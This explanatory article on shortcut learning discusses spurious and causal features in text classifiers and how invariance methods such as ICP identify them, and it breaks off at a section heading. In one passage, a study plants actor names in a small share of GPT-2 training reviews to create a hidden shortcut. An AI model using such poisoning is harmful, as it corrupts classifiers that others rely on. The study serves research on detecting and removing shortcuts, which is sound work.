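# Spurious and Causal Features in Text Classifiers: What Invariance-Based Methods Can and Cannot Identify

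## Text classifiers, shortcuts and environments

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, news sites to flag toxic comments, and researchers to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Developers usually build one by fitting a model to texts that people have already labelled, so the model can pick up any regularity in those texts, including one that has nothing to do with the task. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. One family of remedies involves training on data from several sources and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them. A feature can meet this requirement without being a cause of the label, and much of the theory concerns when this happens.

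### From a text to a label

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a text classifier as two functions. The first turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and the second turns the vector into a label. In the simplest version, the vector counts how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the sentence. Logistic regression then multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Its weights are easy to inspect. When Wang and Culotta fitted such a model to film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights, but so did "spielberg". The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal received a more negative weight than the word "failure".

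Newer classifiers replace the word counts with an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the whole text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) use a compact language model called DistilBERT to turn each text into 768 numbers. They train only the last layer, a single layer of weights that turns those numbers into a label. Many developers also adjust the language model itself, which is called fine-tuning.

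The usual training method is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the labelled examples and looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average error:

$$\text{average error of } f = \frac{\ell(f(x_1),\, y_1) + \ell(f(x_2),\, y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n),\, y_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Logistic regression shows why ERM uses any feature that helps. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that text $i$ has label 1, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in that text, then the slope of the average loss with respect to the weight on feature $j$ is the average of $(p_i - y_i)\,x_{ij}$. That average is zero only when the remaining errors have no association with the feature. As long as some association remains, training changes the weight to lower the loss, regardless of where the association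 came from.

For the same reason, a model may learn a shortcut and nothing more complex. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) points out that if a crude rule already gets most examples right, little error remains to push the model to learn a harder one.

### How length gets into the vector

A comment's vector usually carries information about its length, even if length is not entered as a feature. One old method gives every word its own vector and adds these up. If the word vectors behave like independent draws with mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared magnitude of the sum of $n$ of them is $n^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + n\sigma^2$, which grows with every added word. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) relied on this property when they looked for traces of comment length in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, a study of toxic comments.

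Dividing the sum by $n$ does not quite remove the problem. The expected squared magnitude of the average is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so longer texts tend to get smaller vectors, although the difference fades once a text is long. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) measured how much length information remains by training a second classifier to guess, from the vector alone, which of eight length bands a Wikipedia sentence belonged to. Always guessing the most common band gives 20% accuracy. Averaged word vectors gave 45–65%, and vectors from an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, gave 82–87%. Accuracy on the averaged vectors fell only slightly when Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, so words typical of long sentences cannot be the main explanation. Adragna and colleagues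 treat averaged vectors as free of length information, which seems too strong given these results.

Predicting a text's length from its embedding has since become a routine check; *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) includes a version that sorts lengths into six bands. Large models' internal vectors also encode length. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal vectors of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open language model, to detect specious methodology. It scored 0.92 across subject areas, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.79 after the researchers removed the direction in which the vectors varied with length, so the classifier was probably relying partly on length or something correlated with it. Researchers have also found that the embeddings of longer texts crowd together, though *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes this mainly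 to changes of meaning within a text.

### Environments

An environment is one of several data sources that share a task but differ in distribution. Grunenwald and colleagues give the example of book reviews and tweets, where the classification task is the same but vocabulary and style differ. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e(X, Y)$ of texts $X$ and labels $Y$.

Suppose a developer trains a toxicity filter on comments from two news sites, A and B, which a third site, C, then uses. The example involves two features of a comment, whether it mentions a certain religious group and whether it is short. The invented figures below give the share of comments that human raters call toxic. Sites A and B contribute the same number of training comments. Site C has a strict character limit, so every comment there counts as short.

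| Comments | Site A | Site B | A and B pooled | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 40% | 46% | 43% | 20% |
| Do not mention it | 20% | 14% | 17% | 40% |
| Short | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Long | 20% | 20% | 20% | none |

ERM uses only the pooled column, where the mention is the better of the two predictors. A filter that relies on the mention will make errors on site C, where the relationship is reversed. Adragna and colleagues describe a realistic counterpart in which mentions of racial minorities may predict toxicity strongly on a white supremacist forum and much more weakly on a forum that welcomes diversity.

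What the developer wants is a filter whose average loss $R^e(f)$ stays low even in the worst environment, including those that supplied no training data:

$$\min_f \max_e R^e(f)$$

Site C's comments are not available during training, so the only sign that a feature may be unreliable there is a difference between the first two columns. The mention predicts toxicity more strongly on site B than on site A. Pooling the data removes that difference, so methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) keep the environments separate in order to use it. Comment length predicts toxicity equally well on A and B, so the training data contain no sign that it is useless on C.

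### A causal graph for the toxicity filter

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect. Suppose that in this example heated threads provoke insults and mentions of the group, and make people write short comments. An insult leads raters to label the comment toxic, and the label leads a moderator to remove it. The graph then has arrows from heat to insult, mention and shortness, from insult to label, and from label to removal.

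A parent of the label is a variable with an arrow directly into the label. Here, the insult is the only parent. A descendant of the label, such as removal, is any variable the label influences, directly or through other variables. Heat is a confounder of mention and label because it influences both (the label through insults), which makes them correlated although neither affects the other.

The table follows from this graph if we assume that half of all comments are in heated threads, that half of the comments in those threads contain an insult, and that no comments in calm threads do. Raters call 90% of insulting comments toxic and 10% of the rest, so they call 50% of comments in heated threads toxic and 10% of those in calm ones. On site A, three quarters of the comments that mention the group are in heated threads, so the share called toxic is $0.75 \times 50\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 40\%$.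 On site B, nine tenths are in heated threads, which gives 46%, and on site C one quarter are, which gives 20%. Three quarters of short comments are in heated threads on both A and B, so the share called toxic is 40% on both sites.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, the second adds no information about the first. Label and mention stand in this relation given the insult:

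$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{insult}, \text{mention}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{insult})$$

Raters call 90% of insulting comments toxic whether or not the comment mentions the group, and they do so on all three sites.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. If an editor deletes only the mention from a comment, the chance of a toxic label does not change, even though comments with a mention on site A are toxic twice as often as comments without one. Deleting the insult lowers the chance from 90% to 10%. A change of environment can also amount to an intervention, as with sites A and B, which differ only in how strongly heat produces mentions.

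ERM uses the mention because real vectors record insults imperfectly. They don't clearly represent sarcasm and misspelt slurs that a human rater catches, so the mention and the length of the comment both help predict what the vector leaves out. If the vector recorded insults perfectly, the mention would be redundant, because the remaining errors would have no association with it.

### Evidence that classifiers use shortcuts

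Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). To build large datasets, researchers showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset and about 53% of MultiNLI, although without the premise it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which gives 34–35%.

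The workers' writing habits made the labels partly predictable from the hypotheses alone. Words such as "nobody" and "never" marked contradictions. Length was also a cue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments, perhaps because workers often made an entailed sentence by cutting words from the premise. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the premise-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the others.

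McCoy and colleagues studied a different rule, that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. The rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They counted 2,158 cases in MultiNLI's training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. They then built a test set, HANS, in which half the items break the rule or a narrower variant of it. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including the language model BERT, mostly scored below 10% on those items, where chance is 50%.

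A feature can correlate with the labels in a dataset without a model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which of these features BERT and its successor RoBERTa use. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one surface feature while preserving the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten features that correlated with labels in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Both used the length of the hypothesis, a long-known cue. Neither was affected by the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it correlated very strongly with the labels. On Civil Comments, a collection of toxic and harmless comments from news sites, both models used all ten features. A rewrite can't hold everything else in a text fixed, so each measured effect is an upper bound.

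Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided part of that difficulty by planting the shortcut themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24,862 film reviews and inserted an actor's name in 0.3% of them. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on three versions of each review, one with its original actor, one with the actor from the positive reviews and one with the actor from the negative reviews.

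| Test reviews | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, after about 70 examples in training. When 1% of the training reviews contained names, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor. At a frequency of 0.1%, even a name that matched the verdict only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads (the components that move information between words) in the model's later layers. Switching these off reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6.

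Text length can also act as a planted shortcut, including in larger models. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and four other language models examples in which texts of one class were always long and texts of the other always short. Fine-tuning on 200 such examples made the models less accurate on texts whose length did not fit their class. Placing 16 examples in the prompt, without any training, also reduced accuracy on these texts. The effect generally began at around eight examples, and on one dataset a difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Among models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more or less susceptible.

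The most recent test, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), covers eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, none of them fine-tuned for the task. It uses new inference items written from text that appeared after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have memorised them. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. Seven of the models were also tested on versions with only nouns and verbs left, which removes words such as "not" and "never". On these, the models kept more of their performance on the cue-free items. The two sets differ in other ways (the cue-free hypotheses are longer), but this reversal is hard to explain unless the models were using the removed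 words.

All eight models can also do well without the cues, scoring between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark cannot show whether a model used the cue or the inference when both lead to the same answer.

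## What makes a text feature causal or spurious

Deleting "not" from an inference item removes a well-known cue, but it can also change the correct answer. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever a negation appears is using the word as a shortcut, even though a person reading the whole item needs it to understand the sentence. Any definition of "causal" and "spurious" has to account for such features, and researchers disagree about how.

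### Two definitions

A feature is causal if changing it alone changes the probability of the label. Write $Z$ for the feature, $W$ for every other variable in the causal graph except the label $Y$, and $do(\cdot)$ for an intervention. Then $Z$ is causal if, for some values $z$, $z'$ and $w$,

$$P(Y \mid do(Z=z, W=w)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z=z', W=w))$$

The causal features are therefore the label's parents, such as the insult in the toxicity example.

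"Spurious" is harder to define because it describes an association, and a feature can be associated with the label for several reasons at once. The text may influence the label, the label may influence the text, or something outside both may connect them. A task concerns only one direction of influence between text and label. An association is spurious to the extent that it comes from anything else, including chance, and a feature is spurious if its whole association with the label is spurious. The mention of the group is spurious in this sense. "Not" is a mixed case, as Joshi, Pan and He point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). It affects whether one sentence contradicts another, but crowd workers also tended to write contradictions by negating the premise, which strengthens the association.

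Most of the machine-learning literature uses "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. In 44% of them the stated problem was that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that using it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. A paper could fall into more than one of these groups. Only 12 papers (4%) used the causal definition standard in statistics.

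A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it could be used to predict one from the other for years. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, which can only mean non-predictive in general, because a shortcut does predict the label in the training data. Wang and Culotta set the theory aside and asked two people to mark each word as genuine or spurious, according to whether they would expect it to determine the label, all else being equal. The two agreed on 96% of words, so people seem to share an intuition about single words in short texts. It is less obvious whether the length of a text is genuine or spurious.

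### Which came first, the text or the label

The direction of influence depends on how people produced the data. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) classifies a task as causal if someone produced the label in response to an existing text, and as anti-causal if someone wrote the text in response to an existing label.

Predicting whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful is a causal task, because they read the review before voting. Predicting a film's genre from its description is anti-causal, because the film has a genre before anyone describes it, and rewriting the description would not change that genre. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, built one dataset of each kind from the same Amazon reviews. The label was the helpfulness vote in the causal dataset and whether the product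 carried the tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal one.

The same task can be causal or anti-causal, depending on how the labels were produced. Predicting a message's purpose is anti-causal if the writer stated the purpose before writing, and causal if a stranger guessed it after reading the message. Predicting toxicity labels from human raters is causal for the same reason. Film reviews are anti-causal when the reviewer supplies the star rating, since the verdict shaped the review, but Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that one could equally imagine an annotator who has to read the review to choose a label. Researchers disagree about natural language inference. Veitch and colleagues treat MultiNLI as anti-causal because the crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, while Joshi and colleagues draw the causal arrows from the words to the label.

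The data alone may not settle such a question. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a model in which the label comes first. With probability $\eta$ the label $y$ is $1$, and otherwise it is $-1$. A feature $z$ then follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Working backwards from the feature to the label gives

$$\log \frac{P(y=1 \mid z)}{P(y=-1 \mid z)} = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\, z + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

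This is a logistic regression, the same model a researcher would write down for a feature that influences the label. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires knowing how people collected the data.

Jin and colleagues argue that in a causal task, the process that produces the texts is independent of how readers label them, so unlabelled texts should be of little help in learning the labels. In an anti-causal task, the labels shaped the texts, so unlabelled texts may carry information about the labels. Adapting a classifier to a new environment should be easier in causal tasks, because readers can go on labelling in the same way even if the texts change. Jin and colleagues found these predictions broadly consistent with more than 100 published results on unlabelled data and about 30 on adaptation.

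### How an association arises without a cause

Some features of a text exist because of the label. Suppose reviewers add "Edit: thanks for all the votes!" after their reviews get many "helpful" votes. The phrase would predict votes almost perfectly, but adding it to a new review would not get the review any votes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object to calling such a feature spurious. If the label produces the feature, the two are causally related, and a statistician would not call their correlation spurious. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' own model, the label influences some features to a different degree in each environment. A classifier should not rely on these features, which they call "environmental" rather than "spurious."

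They are right about the statistical usage. Under the definition above, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. When the task is to predict votes from what a review contains, the thank-you note is spurious because it is connected to the votes by the wrong causal path. In genre classification, every useful word is an effect of the label, so counting effects as spurious would leave no features to classify with.

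As an example of confounding, Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also more generous with helpful votes. Positive words then predict votes across the whole shop, even though no shopper votes for a review because it is positive. If the share of books in the shop changes, the strength of the association changes too.

Selection can create an association between things that are unrelated in the wider population. Veitch and colleagues consider a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. As an invented example, suppose that half the films in each genre are good, and that the dataset includes every romantic comedy, 90% of the good horror films and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the horror films in the dataset are good, compared with 50%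 of the romantic comedies. A classifier trained on these reviews would learn to associate "haunted" with praise. Collecting more reviews under the same rule would not remove the association, because the rule creates it.

### Dividing a text by what influences it

Developers often have one factor in mind that should not affect a classifier's predictions. For example, a shop that ranks reviews by predicted helpfulness might not want the ranking to depend on whether a review is positive or negative. Listing every property of a review and working out how each relates to sentiment and helpfulness votes would be impractical, so Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts. The parts are as follows, where $Z$ is the unwanted factor (sentiment) and $Y$ is the label (helpfulness votes).

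| Part of the text | Does sentiment influence it? | Does it influence votes? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_Z^\perp$ | No | It may | Which product the review discusses |
| $X_Y^\perp$ | It may | No | "Great shoes" or "bad shoes", if voters don't care which |
| $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ | Yes | Yes | Extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer |

The parts need not correspond to separate words or sentences. A single adjective can both express sentiment and give the reader useful information about the shoes.

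A classifier can go wrong by using the words in $X_Y^\perp$. They don't influence votes, but they reveal the sentiment, which may predict votes through confounding or selection. The extra detail in $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is a harder case because sentiment can affect votes through it. A very enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which shoppers then find more helpful. A classifier whose prediction must not change when the sentiment changes (a property called counterfactual invariance) would have to ignore this detail as well.

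Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ "purely spurious" when this problem does not arise:

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z$$

This condition means that once we know the sentiment and the part of the text it does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the votes. The enthusiastic customer's review violates the condition because its extra detail still adds information about the votes.

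In an anti-causal task, the label influences the text, and the shared part of the text is whatever both the label and the unwanted factor influence. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the label is a film's star rating, the unwanted factor is its genre, and Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds. Genre and rating might be unrelated across all films, but among reviews that mention Sandler, comedies tend to have good ratings. This association arises as it would under selection, except that the reader does the selecting by looking at the name.

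The graph cannot determine whether a classifier should be allowed to use genre in this way. Veitch and colleagues leave that decision to the analyst, and they would do the same for the enthusiastic customer's extra detail.

### Whether any single word can be trusted

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter position and treat even "amazing" as suspect in a film review. The word can appear in a sarcastic sentence or after "not", so a competent reader would never judge the review by that word alone. They therefore define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means $P(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. They count any departure from 0.5 as an artifact of how people chose or wrote the texts.

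To model where artifacts come from, Gardner and colleagues imagine someone collecting examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, the collector throws the review away with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the positive share is

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

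If the collector discards half of these negative reviews, two thirds of the remaining reviews with "amazing" are positive. As with the horror films, a larger dataset has the same imbalance, but it is easier to detect. The imbalance is detectable for a word that appears in $n$ reviews if the share of those reviews that are positive exceeds $0.5 + z^*/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $z^*$ is the number of standard errors required. With $z^* = 5$, the threshold is 75% for a word that occurs 100 times, but only 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times.

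On the SNLI inference dataset, with the threshold adjusted for three labels, this test flagged far more words than earlier studies had, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model single-word inputs. The predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly flagged for that label than for unflagged words. This is good evidence that weak correlations with common words influence models, though it does not show that every such correlation is a mistake.

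Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews. Their concern is with datasets meant to test whether a machine understands language. Problems arise when researchers apply a similar definition to an ordinary classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as any attribute whose presence changes the probability of the label, and then check whether the model uses it. For toxic comments, their list of spurious features included derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Rewriting comments to remove these words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points, the largest effect of the ten features. In film reviews, removing words like "superb" barely affected the predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that such words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. The same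 argument seems to apply to "idiot", since a toxicity filter is supposed to find insults.

Eisenstein's reply to Gardner and colleagues starts with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

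Eisenstein makes the difference exact with a miniature language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective. The subject does not influence the sentiment, but it can still predict it. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how often pizza is praised and sushi is criticized, and each of these two combinations makes up $(1+\alpha)/4$ of the sentences. If $\alpha = 0.6$, then 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. In another environment $\alpha$ could be negative, which would reverse the correlation.

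The reverse can also happen. The table shows the sentiment of four kinds of sentence.

| Adjective | "is" | "isn't" |
|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | Positive | Negative |
| "disappointing" | Negative | Positive |

If all four are equally common, half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive and so are half of those with "isn't". Neither word predicts sentiment by itself, so the dataset meets the standard set by Gardner and colleagues. But changing either word reverses the sentiment of every sentence, so both words are causal features even though neither is correlated with sentiment.

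This seems to me decisive against using correlation as a definition of spuriousness, though not against using it as a warning sign.

 Eisenstein's own conclusion is that nobody can identify the spurious features of a dataset without knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues keep the word "spurious" for both "Titanic" and "not", but separate them by asking two questions about each. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text would lose its label if another word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label in question. With $Y(\cdot)$ for the label that a text would have after the change, and $x_{-i}$ for the rest of the text,

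$$PN = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ x_{-i},\ Y = y\big)$$

$$PS = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ x_{-i},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

Both measures are then averaged over contexts, and a feature's spuriousness is $1 - PS$. "Titanic" scores low on both, since swapping one film title for another rarely changes a verdict. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition makes almost everything in language spurious to some degree, because context can alter the effect of nearly any word. Necessity is the more useful measure because it distinguishes "not" from "Titanic", which both have low sufficiency.

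Their experiments support the distinction. They compared an irrelevant feature, a "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, with word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which is often necessary for entailment. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained the language model RoBERTa-large only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on the other group. Accuracy hardly varied for "!!" but varied widely for word overlap, and models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap entailments. Erasing word overlap from the model's internal vectors also lowered its accuracy substantially, while erasing "!!" did not.

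The same work qualifies the evidence from HANS, the test set on which models wrongly infer entailment from shared words. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56% of the non-entailment items in HANS, but 94% of the high-overlap non-entailment items in MultiNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

### What it would mean to change the length

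Joshi and colleagues mention text length as a feature that their model could cover. But their definitions require changing a feature while the rest of the text stays the same, and length is a count of the words, so it can't change unless the words do. The result of an intervention on length therefore depends on which words change.

A longer review may get more helpfulness votes because it says more. In that case, the content explains both the length and the votes, so length would be spurious and adding fifty words of padding would not gain votes. But voters might also take length itself as a sign of care. Padding would then gain votes, and length would be causal. The same correlation between length and votes could appear in both cases.

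A longer comment also has more room for an insult. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing one, independently of the others. The chance that a comment of $n$ sentences contains at least one is then $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 2% for one sentence and 18% for ten, so longer comments are more often toxic, unlike in the example of sites A and B. If raters respond only to insults, length is not a parent of the label, because it adds no information about the label once we know whether the comment contains an insult. But interventions on length can have different effects. Lengthening a comment from one sentence to ten raises the chance of an insult to 18% if the author writes nine more sentences with the same 2% chance each, but leaves it at 2% if an editor adds nine sentences about the weather.

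Inference items raise the same difficulty. In the data Ravuru and Srivastava examined, 60% of pairs with a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise were neutral, plausibly because a long hypothesis often adds a claim that the premise leaves open. For example, the premise "A man is walking a dog" does not establish whether he is walking it because his wife is ill. Shortening a hypothesis may change the correct label if it removes such a claim, but not if it removes only redundant words.

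One response is to make length its own variable in the causal graph. *CoLD* (2025) does this for models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, treating a step's length and correctness as separate influences on the grade. It sets length to a reference value while holding correctness fixed. This intervention is clearly defined in the graph and fairly natural in mathematics, where a correct step can be brief or wordy. For a review, someone still has to decide what a version of the reference length would contain.

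Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) accept in *RATE* that interventions on text will always be somewhat ambiguous, and they let the rewriting instructions define them. Asking a language model to make an answer more helpful, for example, is a different intervention from asking it to add relevant information. The model also makes changes it wasn't asked to make, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Typos are gone from both, so they don't affect the comparison.

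They tested the method on a sentiment classifier, using film reviews selected so that long ones were more often positive. Comparing long and short reviews suggested that length had a large effect on the classifier's output. With the double rewrite, the estimated effect was close to zero, however strongly length and positive sentiment were correlated in the selected reviews. The test measured the effect of length on the classifier's prediction, not on the true label.

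The method assumes that the unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length, since lengthening a text tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove content. If content changes with length in this way, the comparison measures the combined effect of both.

### Causes that nobody wants to use

A feature can cause the label even though a developer wants the classifier to ignore it. Suppose raters are more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentions a religious group, even if it contains no insult. The mention then has an arrow into the label, so it is a causal feature by the definition above, and a filter that learns to use it will predict the raters' decisions more accurately. But using it treats harmless comments about the group unfairly, which is the concern about harm that Bell and Wang found in 28% of papers.

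Length can raise the same issue without any question of fairness. If shoppers reward long reviews for being long, length causes votes, but a shop may not want a ranking that encourages padding. It can also be sensible to use a feature that is not a cause, such as moonlight to predict the tides.

A causal analysis can show that the raters respond to the mention, but deciding whether they should requires a judgement about what the label ought to measure. Comparing environments may not reveal the problem if the same raters label the comments from every site, because their bias will be the same on each one.

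## Invariance across environments and the methods that look for it

Comparing environments can only expose a relationship that differs between them, so methods built on such comparisons start from an exact statement of what must stay the same. Let $E$ be the environment a text comes from and $X_S$ a chosen set $S$ of its features. The set is invariant if

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S$$

This means that once we know a text's chosen features, also knowing its environment doesn't help us predict its label. The features can be common in one environment and rare in another, as long as texts that share them have the same chance of each label in every environment.

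Adding a site D to the toxicity example illustrates the criterion. Site D resembles site A, except that 80% of its comments are in heated threads, compared with half of site A's. The table gives the share of comments that raters call toxic.

| What we know about the comment | Site A | Site B | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| It mentions the group | 40% | 46% | 47% |
| It is short | 40% | 40% | 47% |
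| It contains an insult | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The insult passes the invariance test on all three sites. Shortness passes on A and B but fails when D is included. The mention fails by itself but passes together with the insult, because it adds nothing to the prediction once the insult is known. Invariance is therefore a property of a set of features, so a feature that fails alone can belong to a set that passes.

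The criterion also doesn't cover texts that appear in only one environment. Patel (2026) points out in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that invariance has meaning only where the environments overlap. Site C has no long comments, so comparing A and C can't show whether long comments would have the same labels on both.

### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this criterion into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It has three steps:

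1. Test every subset of the candidate features for invariance, including the empty set, at a chosen significance level $\alpha$ (for example 5%).
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject, and report only the features that appear in all of them.
3. For each set kept, calculate a confidence region for its regression coefficients from the pooled data, then merge these regions into one.

For a numerical label and a linear model, the test in the first step checks whether a single regression equation fits every environment equally well. Peters and colleagues give two versions. The faster one fits the regression to all the data and compares the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted labels, across environments. The set fails the test if the average or variance of the residuals in one environment differs from that in the others by more than chance allows. This version also extends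 to logistic regression, where it can compare the average residuals. The slower version leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression to the rest and checks its predictions on the one left out.

With insult, mention and shortness as candidates, there are eight subsets to test. Given enough comments from sites A and B, six subsets pass, including the empty set, because 30% of comments are toxic on both sites. ICP reports only the features that appear in every passing set, so here it reports nothing. Adding site D eliminates the empty set and the set containing only shortness. The four remaining sets all contain the insult, so ICP reports it. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so ICP never reports a feature. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes ICP's output as conservative when the environments disturb too few of the relevant mechanisms.

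Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the test rejected the empty set. Among samples with the same activity of a certain second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that second gene passed. None of the knockouts had targeted either gene. ICP assumes that environments do not change the label's own mechanism, but the researcher need not know which variables they do change. If this assumption holds and the test is valid, the chance that ICP reports any feature that is not a cause is at most $\alpha$.

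A sound test can be hard to build without assuming a particular form for the relationship. Patel tried several test designs that make no such assumption on simulated data where the right answer was known. Two natural designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, against an intended 5%. If a test wrongly rejects the set of true causes, the method can report other features as causes.

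For text, the larger obstacle is the list of candidate features. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so 20 features give about a million and the 768 numbers of a DistilBERT embedding would give about $10^{231}$. Searching them all would be of little use even if it were instant, because a single coordinate of an embedding may not correspond to anything that could cause a label. Later methods work differently, and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes several of them. For example, Bayesian invariant prediction gives every variable a hidden on-off indicator and infers which are on, while Causal Dantzig estimates the causal coefficients of a linear model directly. These methods still start from named variables, but a text classifier has to learn its variables.

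### An example with one cause and one effect

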